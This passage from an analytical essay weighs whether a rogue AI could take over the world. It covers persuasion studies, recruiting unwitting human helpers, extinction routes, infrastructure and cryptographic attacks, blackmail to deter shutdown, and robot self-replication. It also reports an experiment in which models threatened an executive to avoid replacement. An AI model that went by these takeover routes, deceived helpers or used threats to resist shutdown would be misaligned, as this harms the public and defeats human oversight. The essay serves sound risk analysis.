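Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage in the policy debates came largely from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words a message with almost no delay, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage came from the number of factual claims it made, and readers mostly could not tell which were false. This would help an AI deceive people in writing, but it would help less on the telephone, because listeners can't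 take in information that quickly.

The effects also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the researchers could not detect any effect on a new decision about donating.

People in these experiments had agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot tries to persuade people without telling them. They built their own chatbot, and 3,160 people used it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, some people's version began to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version throughout, and some of those had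 one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect. A single open conversation moved it by 21 points. One reason for the difference is that the chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of the covert group, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it.

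The covert approach worked better when the subject was certain to come up. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. The participants' opinions moved about half as much as in the open conversation on basic income, and much of the effect remained three weeks later. A rogue AI could start conversations on any subject it liked, but people are more likely to suspect a stranger who keeps steering the conversation towards a favour.

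### From changed minds to accomplices

Giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than hiding a fugitive. The gift was legal, took a few seconds and went to a well-known charity. An accomplice might have to lie to friends for years and risk prison for something that could not visit or openly pay for a lawyer. An effect that has largely worn off by the spring would not keep many people loyal under those conditions.

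An AI may also be better at making people doubt their views than at winning their loyalty. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which an AI tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's political views. The AI made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that it could make them more confident. An AI with the same limits might find it easier to make an official hesitate before ordering a shutdown than to turn that official into a follower.

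Average effects can be misleading here, though, because an AI could talk to a million people and recruit only the ten most willing. Some people become attached to an AI without any effort on its part. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought it back for paying customers within days, and it did not retire the model from ChatGPT until early 2026. The company changed its plans because users were fond of the model, which had not organised or requested the protest. Those users did nothing illegal, and most of them would presumably have refused to.

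There is also an exception to Timothy B. Lee's claim that serious conspirators need to have known each other in person for years. From 2020 to 2023, an Arizona woman, Christina Chapman, helped North Koreans get remote jobs at more than 300 American companies by keeping their work laptops in her house, so that they seemed to be in the United States. They had first contacted her online. The scheme brought in over $17 million. Chapman was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison, while the North Koreans she had helped stayed out of reach of American law enforcement.

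An AI could probably find a helper like Christina Chapman. Keeping ten such helpers working and out of prison would be harder. If each has a 5% chance every month of quitting, talking or getting caught, the chance that all ten last a year is about 0.2%. At 1% a month, it is still only about 30%. Mexico's cartels, which can pay members well and credibly threaten to kill them, had to recruit at least 350 people a week to replace their losses, according to an estimate published in the journal *Science* in 2023.

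The AI could protect itself by telling each helper very little. Someone who thinks they work for a small software company can rent servers, receive parcels and let in an electrician, and could not reveal the AI's involvement if the police questioned them. But these helpers have not agreed to take risks for an AI, so most would probably stop work if they found out they were working for one, and some would call the police.

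## Whether it could do worldwide damage, and why that is not the same as ruling

An AI that could not find enough willing helpers might try to frighten people into obeying it. It would need to be able to do serious damage, and it might well gain that ability before it could do much else, because destroying things is easier than running them. A single break at the weakest point on the line can stop a railway, but running one requires the track, signals, power and drivers to work together every day.

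Public debate often blurs the difference between doing worldwide damage and ruling the world. Many people who work on AI give a "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some of them use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability at 99.99%, and Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Those two would disagree under any definition, but people with closer estimates may be estimating the probability of different events.

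### What it would take to kill everyone

Vermeer, who also studied ways of fighting a rogue AI, examined the most extreme kind of damage, human extinction, in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), with his RAND colleagues Lathrop and Moon. Their starting hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. A collapse of civilisation with survivors did not count. They analysed how an AI might exploit three dangers that people commonly regard as existential: nuclear war, disease and climate change.

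Nuclear war looked the least likely to cause extinction. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them. Even if an AI launched them all, the researchers think the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave some people alive. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

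Disease was harder to dismiss, and the researchers could not rule it out as a route to extinction, though they could not tell whether it was a likely one. An illness that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might eventually be enough to revive the species. To cause extinction, an AI would also have to reach the many survivors in communities that had cut themselves off.

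They also concluded that ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, since people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the study's conclusion that this is "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The researchers added that they did not see clearly how an AI would do this, because it would have to hide an enormous industrial effort from international monitors.

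The hypothesis therefore did rather badly, since two of the three cases may refute it. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard for an AI to achieve but "not completely out of the realm of possibility". A scholarly review, *Extinction of the human species*, reaches a similar judgement about extinction from any cause.

The RAND researchers found that an AI would need four things, and that its attempt would fail if it lacked any of them:

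- the objective of causing extinction, since none of the three scenarios could happen by accident
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers, because the AI would still have work to do after society had collapsed

In the disease scenario, they expected that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

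An AI that wanted to rule would also need much of what is on this list. It would not need to aim for extinction, and it could keep its human maintainers, but it would still need control of physical systems and a great deal of human cooperation. The study is more useful as an account of these obstacles than as a survey of possible methods, because it covers only three dangers, all of them familiar. It will therefore not reassure people who expect a superintelligence to win by means no one can foresee.

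Vermeer does not think the remaining risk justifies halting AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits. That is a value judgement, and someone could accept all the study's calculations and still disagree. He also recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and watching more closely for pandemics. These measures would help whether the danger came from an AI, a government or bad luck.

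### Whether control would come before extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works on dangers to humanity's survival, replied that the study had asked the wrong question, because people who seize power seldom do it by killing all their subjects. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could kill everyone afterwards, by any method and over any length of time.

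The reply is right that unlimited time would remove most of the difficulties RAND found. An AI that already ruled would control the inspectors, so it would not need to hide a chemical plant from them. But this assumes the AI has already taken over, and an AI that can't take over never gets unlimited time. By the Observatory's own account, an AI would not win control through its ability to kill everyone, so evidence that it could cause extinction would do little to show that it could take over.

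Rotterdam is also weaker evidence than it seems, because German troops were already fighting inside the Netherlands when the bombs fell. They also threatened to bomb Utrecht next. Over the following year, German bombing killed more than 40,000 British civilians, roughly seven times the share of the Dutch population killed at Rotterdam, but Britain did not surrender, and Germany had no army there. An AI that could do damage from a distance but had nobody on the ground would be in much the same position as Germany was against Britain.

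Even in the Netherlands, the occupiers relied on Dutch civil servants, police and railway workers to run the country. When about 30,000 railway workers went on strike in September 1944, the Germans had to bring in their own crews to keep military trains moving. An AI without capable robots would have no crews of its own, so it would have to find other people willing to do the work. As long as it needed them, it would have a strong reason to keep them alive.

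### Attacks on power, fuel and computers

Damage short of extinction is a more immediate worry. Ortutay reports that an AI takeover of the internet could mean attacks on electrical grids, water and transport systems, and financial institutions. Three earlier disruptions give some idea of how far such damage might spread and how long repairs would take.

On 23 December 2015, hackers attacked the computers of three regional power companies in Ukraine within half an hour of one another and cut power to about 225,000 customers. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, attributes the attack to the Russian state. The companies switched to manual operation and restored power within hours, but Claims Journal's *Ukraine Power Grid Hack Was Sophisticated* (2016) reports that they were still running under constraints more than two months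 later.

The Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, according to the Senate Republican Policy Committee (2021). In May 2021 a criminal gang locked some of the pipeline owner's business computers. GAO's *Colonial Pipeline Cyberattack Highlights Need for Better Federal and Private-Sector Preparedness* (2021) explains that investigators saw no sign that the gang had reached the systems that control the pipeline itself. The company disconnected those systems as a precaution, which stopped the fuel. Deliveries to all markets had resumed by 13 May, six days after the company discovered the attack, but by then worried drivers had emptied 16,000 filling stations, according to Hulsey (2021).

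Much of the harm in that case came from people's reactions. The company did not know how far the gang had got, and drivers worried there might be no petrol the next week. An AI might therefore cause a shutdown by making operators doubt their own systems, even if it could not control those systems.

The largest of the three disruptions was an accident. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world. That was less than 1% of all Windows devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*). The insurance services firm Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies lost more than $5 billion (CBS News, *CrowdStrike says more than 97% of Windows sensors are back online*). Within ten days about 99% of CrowdStrike's software was running again (CRN, *CrowdStrike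 Says 99 Percent Of Windows Sensors Now Online*).

That recovery was quick partly because nobody was working against it. A rogue AI could keep attacking while technicians made repairs. Suppose it disables a fraction *a* of the working computers each day, and technicians restore a fraction *r* of the broken ones. The share out of action eventually settles at

share out of action = *a* ÷ (*a* + *r*).

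If technicians fix 30% of the broken machines each day and the AI disables 1% of the working ones, about 3% of all machines will be down at any time. If the AI disables 10% a day, the share rises to 25%. The AI would have to keep finding new weaknesses to maintain that pace, because technicians would close the old ones. But technicians would make repairs more slowly if the attack also cut off their telephones and electricity.

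Nobody knows how intense an AI's attacks could become. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) said it was unknown exactly what AI-run cyber operations would be able to do, or when. It advised governments to make critical infrastructure more resilient without waiting to find out. None of the publicised break-ins of 2026 involved a prolonged attack on a power grid.

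Ukraine also shows how little control such damage can bring. Since 2022 Russia has gone beyond hacking and bombarded the country's power system, causing widespread blackouts by the winter of 2024, but repair crews kept working and Ukraine kept fighting. A country that had handed its grid to an AI and dismissed its engineers would recover more slowly.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of late 2026

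An AI could do wider damage if it could break the cryptography that computers rely on. Cryptography keeps messages secret and provides digital signatures, which show that an instruction or software update came from the person or company it names. Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, notes that it protects things as different as bank log-ins and a city's electrical grid. An AI that could forge signatures might pass off its own orders as a minister's.

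This possibility became less remote on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies had reported them to the US government and did not publish the methods.

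American officials had already given a partial warning on 2 December. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government bodies said the discoveries affected some systems in current use but did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". They did not say which systems. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), outside experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still adopt new methods quickly.

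The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, designed to withstand future quantum computers. It rests on different mathematics, and Anthropic and OpenAI say it does not share the newly found weaknesses, though it may have others. A few days earlier, Anthropic had published separate results on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The results do not provide a practical attack, but *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company was "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. NIST (2026), the US agency that sets the standards, assessed Anthropic's results and remains confident in the standards.

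A rogue AI that found the same weaknesses could use them against any organisation that had not yet switched, so the speed of the switch matters. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought theirs forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Matishak and Martin report that US federal agencies have until 2030 to protect the exchange of encryption keys on their most important systems, and until 2031 to replace the digital signatures. Switching cannot protect data that somebody has already copied, and the NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later.

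These discoveries support the view that a capable AI would find openings people had missed. Because the companies' researchers found them first and told the government, defenders could start repairs before any known attack. An AI that had broken away from its developer would have had no reason to tell anyone.

Breaking cryptography would still be more useful for disruption than for governing. A forged order from a minister would work only until the minister went on television to deny it. If forgery became widespread, people would learn to ignore electronic orders, including the AI's own. An AI that kept its savings in cryptocurrency might also lose them, since those currencies depend on digital signatures too.

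### When a threat could make people obey

An AI might get more from the power to destroy by threatening to use it. Whether people should give in depends on the harm *H* that the AI threatens, the cost *D* of doing what it asks, the probability *q* that it will strike if they refuse, and the probability *s* that it will strike even if they obey. Refusing costs *q* × *H* on average, and obeying costs *D* + *s* × *H*, so obeying is cheaper only when

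*D* < (*q* − *s*) × *H*.

Suppose an AI threatens a blackout that would cost $100 billion and demands something worth $10 billion. If the government thinks the chance of a blackout is 30% if it refuses and 5% if it obeys, obeying reduces its expected loss by $25 billion, which is more than the demand would cost. If it thinks the chance would still be 25% after obeying, the reduction is only $5 billion and it should refuse. An AI that had deceived its developers, and whose copies might not honour one another's bargains, would find it hard to persuade a government that the risk would be low if it obeyed.

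The formula also shows why small demands work better than large ones. Colonial Pipeline paid a ransom of about $4.4 million on the day it discovered the attack, according to CHDS's *2021 Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Attack*. A long shutdown would have cost far more. The pipeline still took until 12 May to return to normal, and a month after the attack the US Justice Department seized most of the bitcoin. The gang could never decide where the fuel went. If it had demanded permanent control of the company, the owners would have had far less reason to give in. An AI that demanded control of a country would have to threaten something its people feared more than losing control for good.

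Even nuclear weapons have not worked very well for blackmail. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined 210 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force another state to change its behaviour, and found that threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. Nuclear weapons seem much better at deterring attacks. North Korea's have helped protect its government without giving it any say in how South Korea is run.

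An AI might use threats in the same defensive way. It could warn governments that hospitals would lose power if anyone touched its servers, and so gain time to gather money, machines and helpers. It would only need officials to hold back, which is easier to obtain and to check than years of active service. This is probably the most dangerous use of blackmail, because it would protect the AI while it was still weak enough to stop.

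Ruling by threats would require much more than the ability to cause damage. A government makes an enormous number of small decisions, and officials who hated the AI could carry out its orders slowly or badly. The AI could hardly punish every minor failure with a citywide blackout, so it would need inspectors, lesser punishments and rewards for people who cooperated. It would gradually have to build its own administration.

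### What threats cost an AI that needs its victims

If the AI threatened to destroy the power grid it runs on, officials would have good reason to doubt the threat. Its largest threats become less believable the more it depends on the people it threatens.

It could make smaller threats, or threaten places far from its own servers. It could also exploit what officials didn't know, such as where its servers were or how long its backup power would last. And an AI that expected to be deleted soon would have little left to lose, which might make its threats more convincing to a government that was closing in. But an AI would gain nothing from revenge after it was deleted, so to make its threats credible, it would have to show that the attack would follow automatically, or that other copies would survive to benefit from its reputation.

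Proving that it could do the damage would also make the damage harder to do. A state can test one nuclear bomb and still have the rest of its arsenal, but an AI that demonstrated a secret way into a power company's computers would show defenders what to repair, and other companies would check for the same fault. If it revealed that it could break widely used cryptography, it would probably give governments a strong reason to replace that cryptography sooner.

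It would also lose the protection of anonymity. In RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, players were much more willing to work with China once they knew that AI agents were responsible. An AI could pose as a human gang, but a gang asking to run the army would be less believable than one asking for money.

Blackmailing individuals with their secrets avoids some of these problems, because it leaves the power stations standing and the victim has a reason to keep quiet. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave AI models access to a fictional company's email, which showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace them. Some models threatened to expose him in as many as 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the result is weak evidence of how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use, but it shows that they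 could think of blackmail without anyone suggesting it.

A few frightened officials could delay a shutdown or approve a contract. Controlling a government through fear would take many more, and with that many involved, somebody would probably go to the police. The officials who stayed silent would still need engineers and clerks to carry out their orders. An AI that had its own power supply and could make its own repairs would have much less to lose from wrecking everyone else's power supply, so people would have to take its threats far more seriously.

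## Whether it could run power, chips and factories without people

An AI that ignored every government would still need electricity, working chips and replacements for whatever broke, and people now do nearly all the work of providing them. How soon the AI would have trouble without those people depends on how much hardware it was trying to run.

### Keeping one data centre running for a year

The need for electricity would not by itself stop an AI running on one server from hiding in a warehouse. A server with eight accelerators, enough for one copy of a trillion-parameter model, draws about 12 kilowatts, the figure used in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. That is about 105,000 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly what ten American homes use. About 300 square metres of solar panels in a sunny place could supply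 that on average, with batteries for the night and many more for a cloudy week. A diesel generator would burn about 28,000 litres a year, roughly one road tanker.

A 100-megawatt data centre depends on the grid, because its stored diesel would last only a day or two and it would then need about 20 tankers a day. The grid needs constant attention, and American electric utilities employ about 400,000 people. Gas-fired power stations depend on pipelines that other people run, storms bring down lines, and a new large transformer can take two years or more to arrive. The grid in Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds in April 2025, and engineers needed most of a day to restore it. If everybody stopped work at once, most grids would probably fail within days, although a few dams and solar farms might keep small areas powered for longer.

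A cooling failure leaves the least time to respond. If the pumps stop, a densely packed room of AI servers overheats within minutes, and the servers then switch themselves off to avoid damage.

Parts wear out more slowly. Meta reported in 2024 that a 54-day training run on 16,384 accelerators had 419 unexpected interruptions. Faulty accelerators or faults in their memory caused about half of them. If all those faults were permanent, about 9% of accelerators would fail each year. At that rate, if a copy of a model needs six of the eight accelerators in its server and nobody replaces any, the chance that at least six still work is 97% after one year and 37% after five. This estimate overstates accelerator failures, because a restart often clears a fault, but it omits failures of fans, power supplies and disks.

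Computers can run for a long time without technicians if people prepare them for it. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container of more than 850 servers off the Orkney Islands in Scotland, and raised it two years later. Fewer than ten servers had failed, a failure rate about an eighth of that on land. But the electricity came through a cable from the Orkney grid, which people maintained throughout.

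An AI would also need the network to act outside its own building. Fishing gear, anchors and other hazards damage undersea cables 150 to 200 times a year, and crews on specialised ships repair them.

| What the AI loses | How long a large data centre could probably carry on |
|---|---|
| Cooling | Minutes |
| Grid power | A day or two, on stored fuel |
| Technicians and spare parts | Months, or perhaps a few years with fewer and fewer working machines |
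| New chips | A decade or more, if it began with a large stock |

These are rough estimates, since nobody has tried walking away from a large data centre to see what happens.

### What replacement chips require

Chips are the hardest item on the list to make, but an AI could go longest without new ones. If there are ten million accelerators in the world and 9% of those still working fail each year, 3.9 million will still work after ten years and nearly a million after 25. Old equipment tends to fail faster than that, but an AI that controlled all ten million could still put off building a chip factory for years. An AI that wanted to expand, or that held only a few servers, would need new chips much sooner.

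The consultancy Deloitte estimated that more than two million people worked in the chip industry worldwide in 2021. Making a leading chip takes more than 1,000 steps and three months or longer. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the chip's finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Each machine contains about 100,000 parts and costs roughly $200 million. ASML has thousands of suppliers and more than 40,000 employees, and it ships fewer than 60 of these machines a year. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips, employs more than 80,000 people. Other companies make the memory, and Japanese firms make most of the light-sensitive chemicals.

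Building even one advanced chip factory in a new country is hard, even when people cooperate. TSMC started building its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2021. It already knew how to make the chips, and it had money, customers and the backing of the American government. In 2023 it announced a delay because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. Production began in late 2024.

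An AI would not have to copy today's chip industry, because companies have built it to make cheap chips in enormous numbers. An electron beam, for example, can draw patterns as fine as those made by ASML's machines. But it can take many hours or days to pattern a wafer that an ASML machine exposes in less than half a minute, so a company that made accelerators this way would go bankrupt. An AI with no competitors might accept the delay. It would still need very pure silicon, chemicals, vacuum pumps and measuring instruments, and nobody knows how small a set of factories could supply them all.

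### How many robots there are

Robots would have to do all this work. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 release from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, puts the number of industrial robots in use in 2025 at 5 million. China installed 59% of that year's new robots. The federation expects factories to install 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which is steady but not explosive growth. Most industrial robots are arms fixed in one place, so they can't move around a site to repair equipment such as a broken pump.

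Humanoid robots would fit better into buildings designed for people, but there are far fewer of them. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025. The robotics federation counts only about 7,000 sold that year because it includes only full-size models for commercial use (LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 for the first nine months of 2026 (DIGITIMES, *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊*, 2026).

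| Type of robot | Latest count |
|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use | 5 million (2025) |
| Industrial robots installed in a year | More than 600,000 (2025) |
| Humanoids made or shipped | About 16,000 (2025); more than 38,000 (January to September 2026) |
| Four-legged robots made in a year | About 81,000 (2025) |
| Drones made in a year | About 16 million (2025) |
| Wheeled robots made in a year, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million (2025) |

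Figures for humanoid robot shipments are uncertain. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates for the first half of 2026 ranging from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone.

Few of these robots do the sort of work an AI would need. More than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research, education and collecting training data, according to Counterpoint figures reported in 杨 (2026), *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. Another 19% guided visitors or served shoppers. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, or about 4,000 robots between them. Some work on production lines for electronics and car parts. But the robotics federation says that most uses are specialised and that a person often has to control the robot remotely. Denain and Rivière think most of today's humanoids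 can do little useful work.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that robots' bodies are good enough but their control is not. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, and he does not think current systems are close to it. People began using remotely controlled machines to handle radioactive material in the 1940s, and later used them to build structures under the sea and perform surgery. An AI that could do any remote job could also steer machines like these. AI already controls robots that fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

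He is probably right that better control would make existing hardware far more useful. His examples are less helpful for judging whether an AI could do without people, because a crew has to launch the submersible and repair it afterward.

### How long robots would take to multiply

If robots could build more robots, and the factories and power stations to go with them, a small number could become a large one:

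time needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ starting stock).

Going from 10,000 robots to one billion takes 16.6 doublings. A billion robots running around the clock would put in as many hours as about four billion people working full time, which is more than the world's workforce.

| Doubling time | Time from 10,000 robots to one billion |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 33 years |
| 1 year | 17 years |
| 6 months | 8 years |
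| 1 month | 17 months |
| 1 week | 4 months |

The initial number of robots matters much less than the doubling time. Starting with 40,000 instead of 10,000 saves only two doublings. The target matters a little more, because an AI whose only goal was to keep itself running would not need to replace everybody. If ten million robots were enough for a small self-sufficient industry, reaching that number from 10,000 would take ten doublings.

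Production of humanoids has recently doubled about every six months, which is a poor guide to how fast robots could build more robots because people still build them. Denain and Rivière also call the trend anomalous because it started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. The tightest constraint on production is the supply of reducers, precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world's entire current output of these gears would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

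Denain and Rivière also consider what would happen if, at the end of 2027, robots suddenly became good enough for most manual work and demand soared. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. Denain and Rivière think that annual output of 5 to 10 million is plausible by the end of 2030, and that more than 15 million would require unusual luck.

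The estimate is based partly on wartime production, which grew very quickly but not immediately. During the Second World War, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, with enormous government funding. The estimate assumes that human engineers and workers are in charge, and it leaves out robots that build robots, the factor that matters most for an AI working without people.

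### The industrial explosion

To try to fill the gap, Binder starts with American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. A car plant buys steel, for example, and the steelworks buys electricity and machinery, some of which contains steel. He then assumes that robots and AI do all the work and that industry uses everything it makes to expand. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate such an economy's maximum growth rate.

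If output grows at a continuous rate of *g* a year, it doubles every 0.69 ÷ *g* years. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder allows for robots at $30,000 each, more expensive mining, a switch away from fossil fuels, and delays while new factories are built. With factories on wartime schedules, *g* is 0.59, so output doubles every 1.2 years. If every plant ran every hour of the week, it would double in about nine months. More expensive robots would not change this very much. In a calculation that leaves out mining, energy and delays and assumes present operating hours, output also doubles every 1.2 years, rising to 2.1 years if robots and computing cost ten times as much.

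The physical economy now takes decades to double, mainly because new factories are useless without workers to staff them. If factories could also make robots to do that work, the supply of workers would no longer limit growth in this way.

Binder assumes no new technology beyond what is needed to replace labour, while others expect much faster growth. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times of a week and how natural resources would limit growth. Forethought, where both work, uses living things to gauge how fast a physical system can copy itself. One reader objects that evolution may not have found the fastest possible rate, just as a cheetah's top speed is not the limit for a machine. The objection is fair, but it shows only that faster doubling might be possible and gives no reason to expect it soon.

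Weekly doubling would require a great deal of new technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could supply it. It estimates that to fit a century of progress into a decade, research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over those ten years. In its conservative scenario, AI raises research effort ten-million-fold, enough for more than 300 years of progress.

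Those figures assume that progress depends on thinking alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that physical experiments would slow progress too much. But in a footnote they consider a model in which extra researchers help less and less because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. In that model, the same ten-million-fold increase makes progress only about 13 times faster, even if ideas never get harder to find. They admit that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear" on those assumptions. A doubling time of about a year is based on factories that already exist, so it is much better supported than a doubling time of a week.

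Even the one-year figure assumes an economy already reorganised around making machines, whereas today's economy devotes much of its output to things like restaurant meals and makes very few machine tools. Binder thinks that if AI capable of all this arrived today, overall production would take several years to double. He expects electricity generation would double in about four years, and again in the next two. A person who reposted an interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), comments that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

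Another weakness of the tables is that they record dollars, and one category can cover thousands of different products. They can show that an economy spends enough on semiconductor machinery, but not whether robots could make every lens and valve in that machinery.

Binder points out that if robots could do 19 of every 20 tasks, the workers freed from those tasks could move to the remaining one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. This is a sound argument about growth, but the remaining task would be a serious problem for an AI that wants to be rid of people, because an industry 20 times the size of today's would still stop if the people doing that task stopped working.

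In a 1980 NASA study, engineers designed a lunar factory that would build copies of itself from the Moon's soil. They estimated that it could make 90% to 96% of its own parts by weight. The rest, including microchips and precision instruments, would have to come from Earth.

A rogue AI would also find it very hard to build such an industry in secret. If it started with 10,000 robots and doubled the number every year, it would have 320,000 after five years, along with mines, power stations and factories that anybody could photograph from space. Governments could bomb these sites while there were still few of them.

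An AI might not need secrecy if people built the industry for their own reasons. By Binder's arithmetic, a $30,000 robot that replaced $30-an-hour workers around the clock would cover its cost in six weeks, so investors would rush to buy such robots. He thinks regulation would slow this down but could hardly stop it, because some government would always allow the robots and the factories would be built there. An AI that waited could then take over machines that their owners had built and defended.

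### Molecular machines and engineered organisms

Molecular machines might let an AI do without steelworks and chip factories. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed machines called assemblers, which would build things, including other assemblers, by putting reactive molecules exactly where they were wanted. He imagined one that copied itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings there would be more than 68 billion, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they had not run out of raw material long before. At that speed, the 16.6 doublings that would take ordinary robots 17 years, at one doubling a year, would take less than five hours.

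Bostrom and Yudkowsky both discussed the idea. In one version, a superintelligence designs proteins that assemble themselves into simple machines, and gets people in ordinary laboratories to make the first batch. The AI could then grow its industry quickly and out of sight, and it would no longer need ASML, TSMC or the electricity company.

Chemists and physicists have mostly been sceptical. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that a machine made of atoms would have fingers too fat to handle single atoms, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in cells, already put molecules in the right places. Smalley answered that these work in water and can make only the materials that water-based chemistry allows. The physicist Richard Jones added in *Soft Machines*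 (2004) that everything at this scale shakes constantly and tends to stick together. Cells use floppy molecules that exploit the shaking, while Drexler's designs rely on rigid gears and bearings.

In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that anyone would develop self-reproducing machines of this kind in the foreseeable future. The American review of 2006 that Lee cites left the question open. Assemblers may still be possible, since ribosomes show that something like them can exist. The argument is about how far beyond biology anyone could go.

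Researchers have been able to move single atoms with the tip of a microscope since 1989, though very slowly. In 2017 chemists in Manchester reported a molecular machine that could make any of four products, depending on its instructions. AI now routinely designs new proteins, which makes the first step of the Bostrom and Yudkowsky version easier than it looked in 2014. But as of late 2026 nobody has publicly shown a general-purpose assembler, or an artificial molecular-scale machine that can build a copy of itself from simple chemicals.

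Living cells copy themselves, and some bacteria do it in 20 minutes. Companies use engineered yeast and bacteria to make insulin and other drugs, so an AI might use organisms to make fuel or building materials. It could not use them to make AI accelerators or high-voltage cable, which are very different from anything cells produce. Biologists also don't understand cells well enough to do all this. In 2016 a team built a bacterium with only 473 genes, close to the fewest it could live on, and did not know what 149 of them did. An AI would probably learn faster than biologists have, but it would still have to grow cells and watch them. It would also still need chips, unless it could run on living tissue.

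### Ruling the people who do the work

An AI could avoid all these difficulties by leaving the work to people. There are already enough electricians, cable crews and chip engineers to do it. On this argument, an AI could take over while it still relied on people, and would need to be self-sufficient only before it could do without them.

The argument is correct but incomplete. It explains why Sable keeps people alive, but the AI would then have to keep a whole society going. The 400,000 people who run America's power supply need food, fuel, doctors and schools for their children, and so do the people who provide those.

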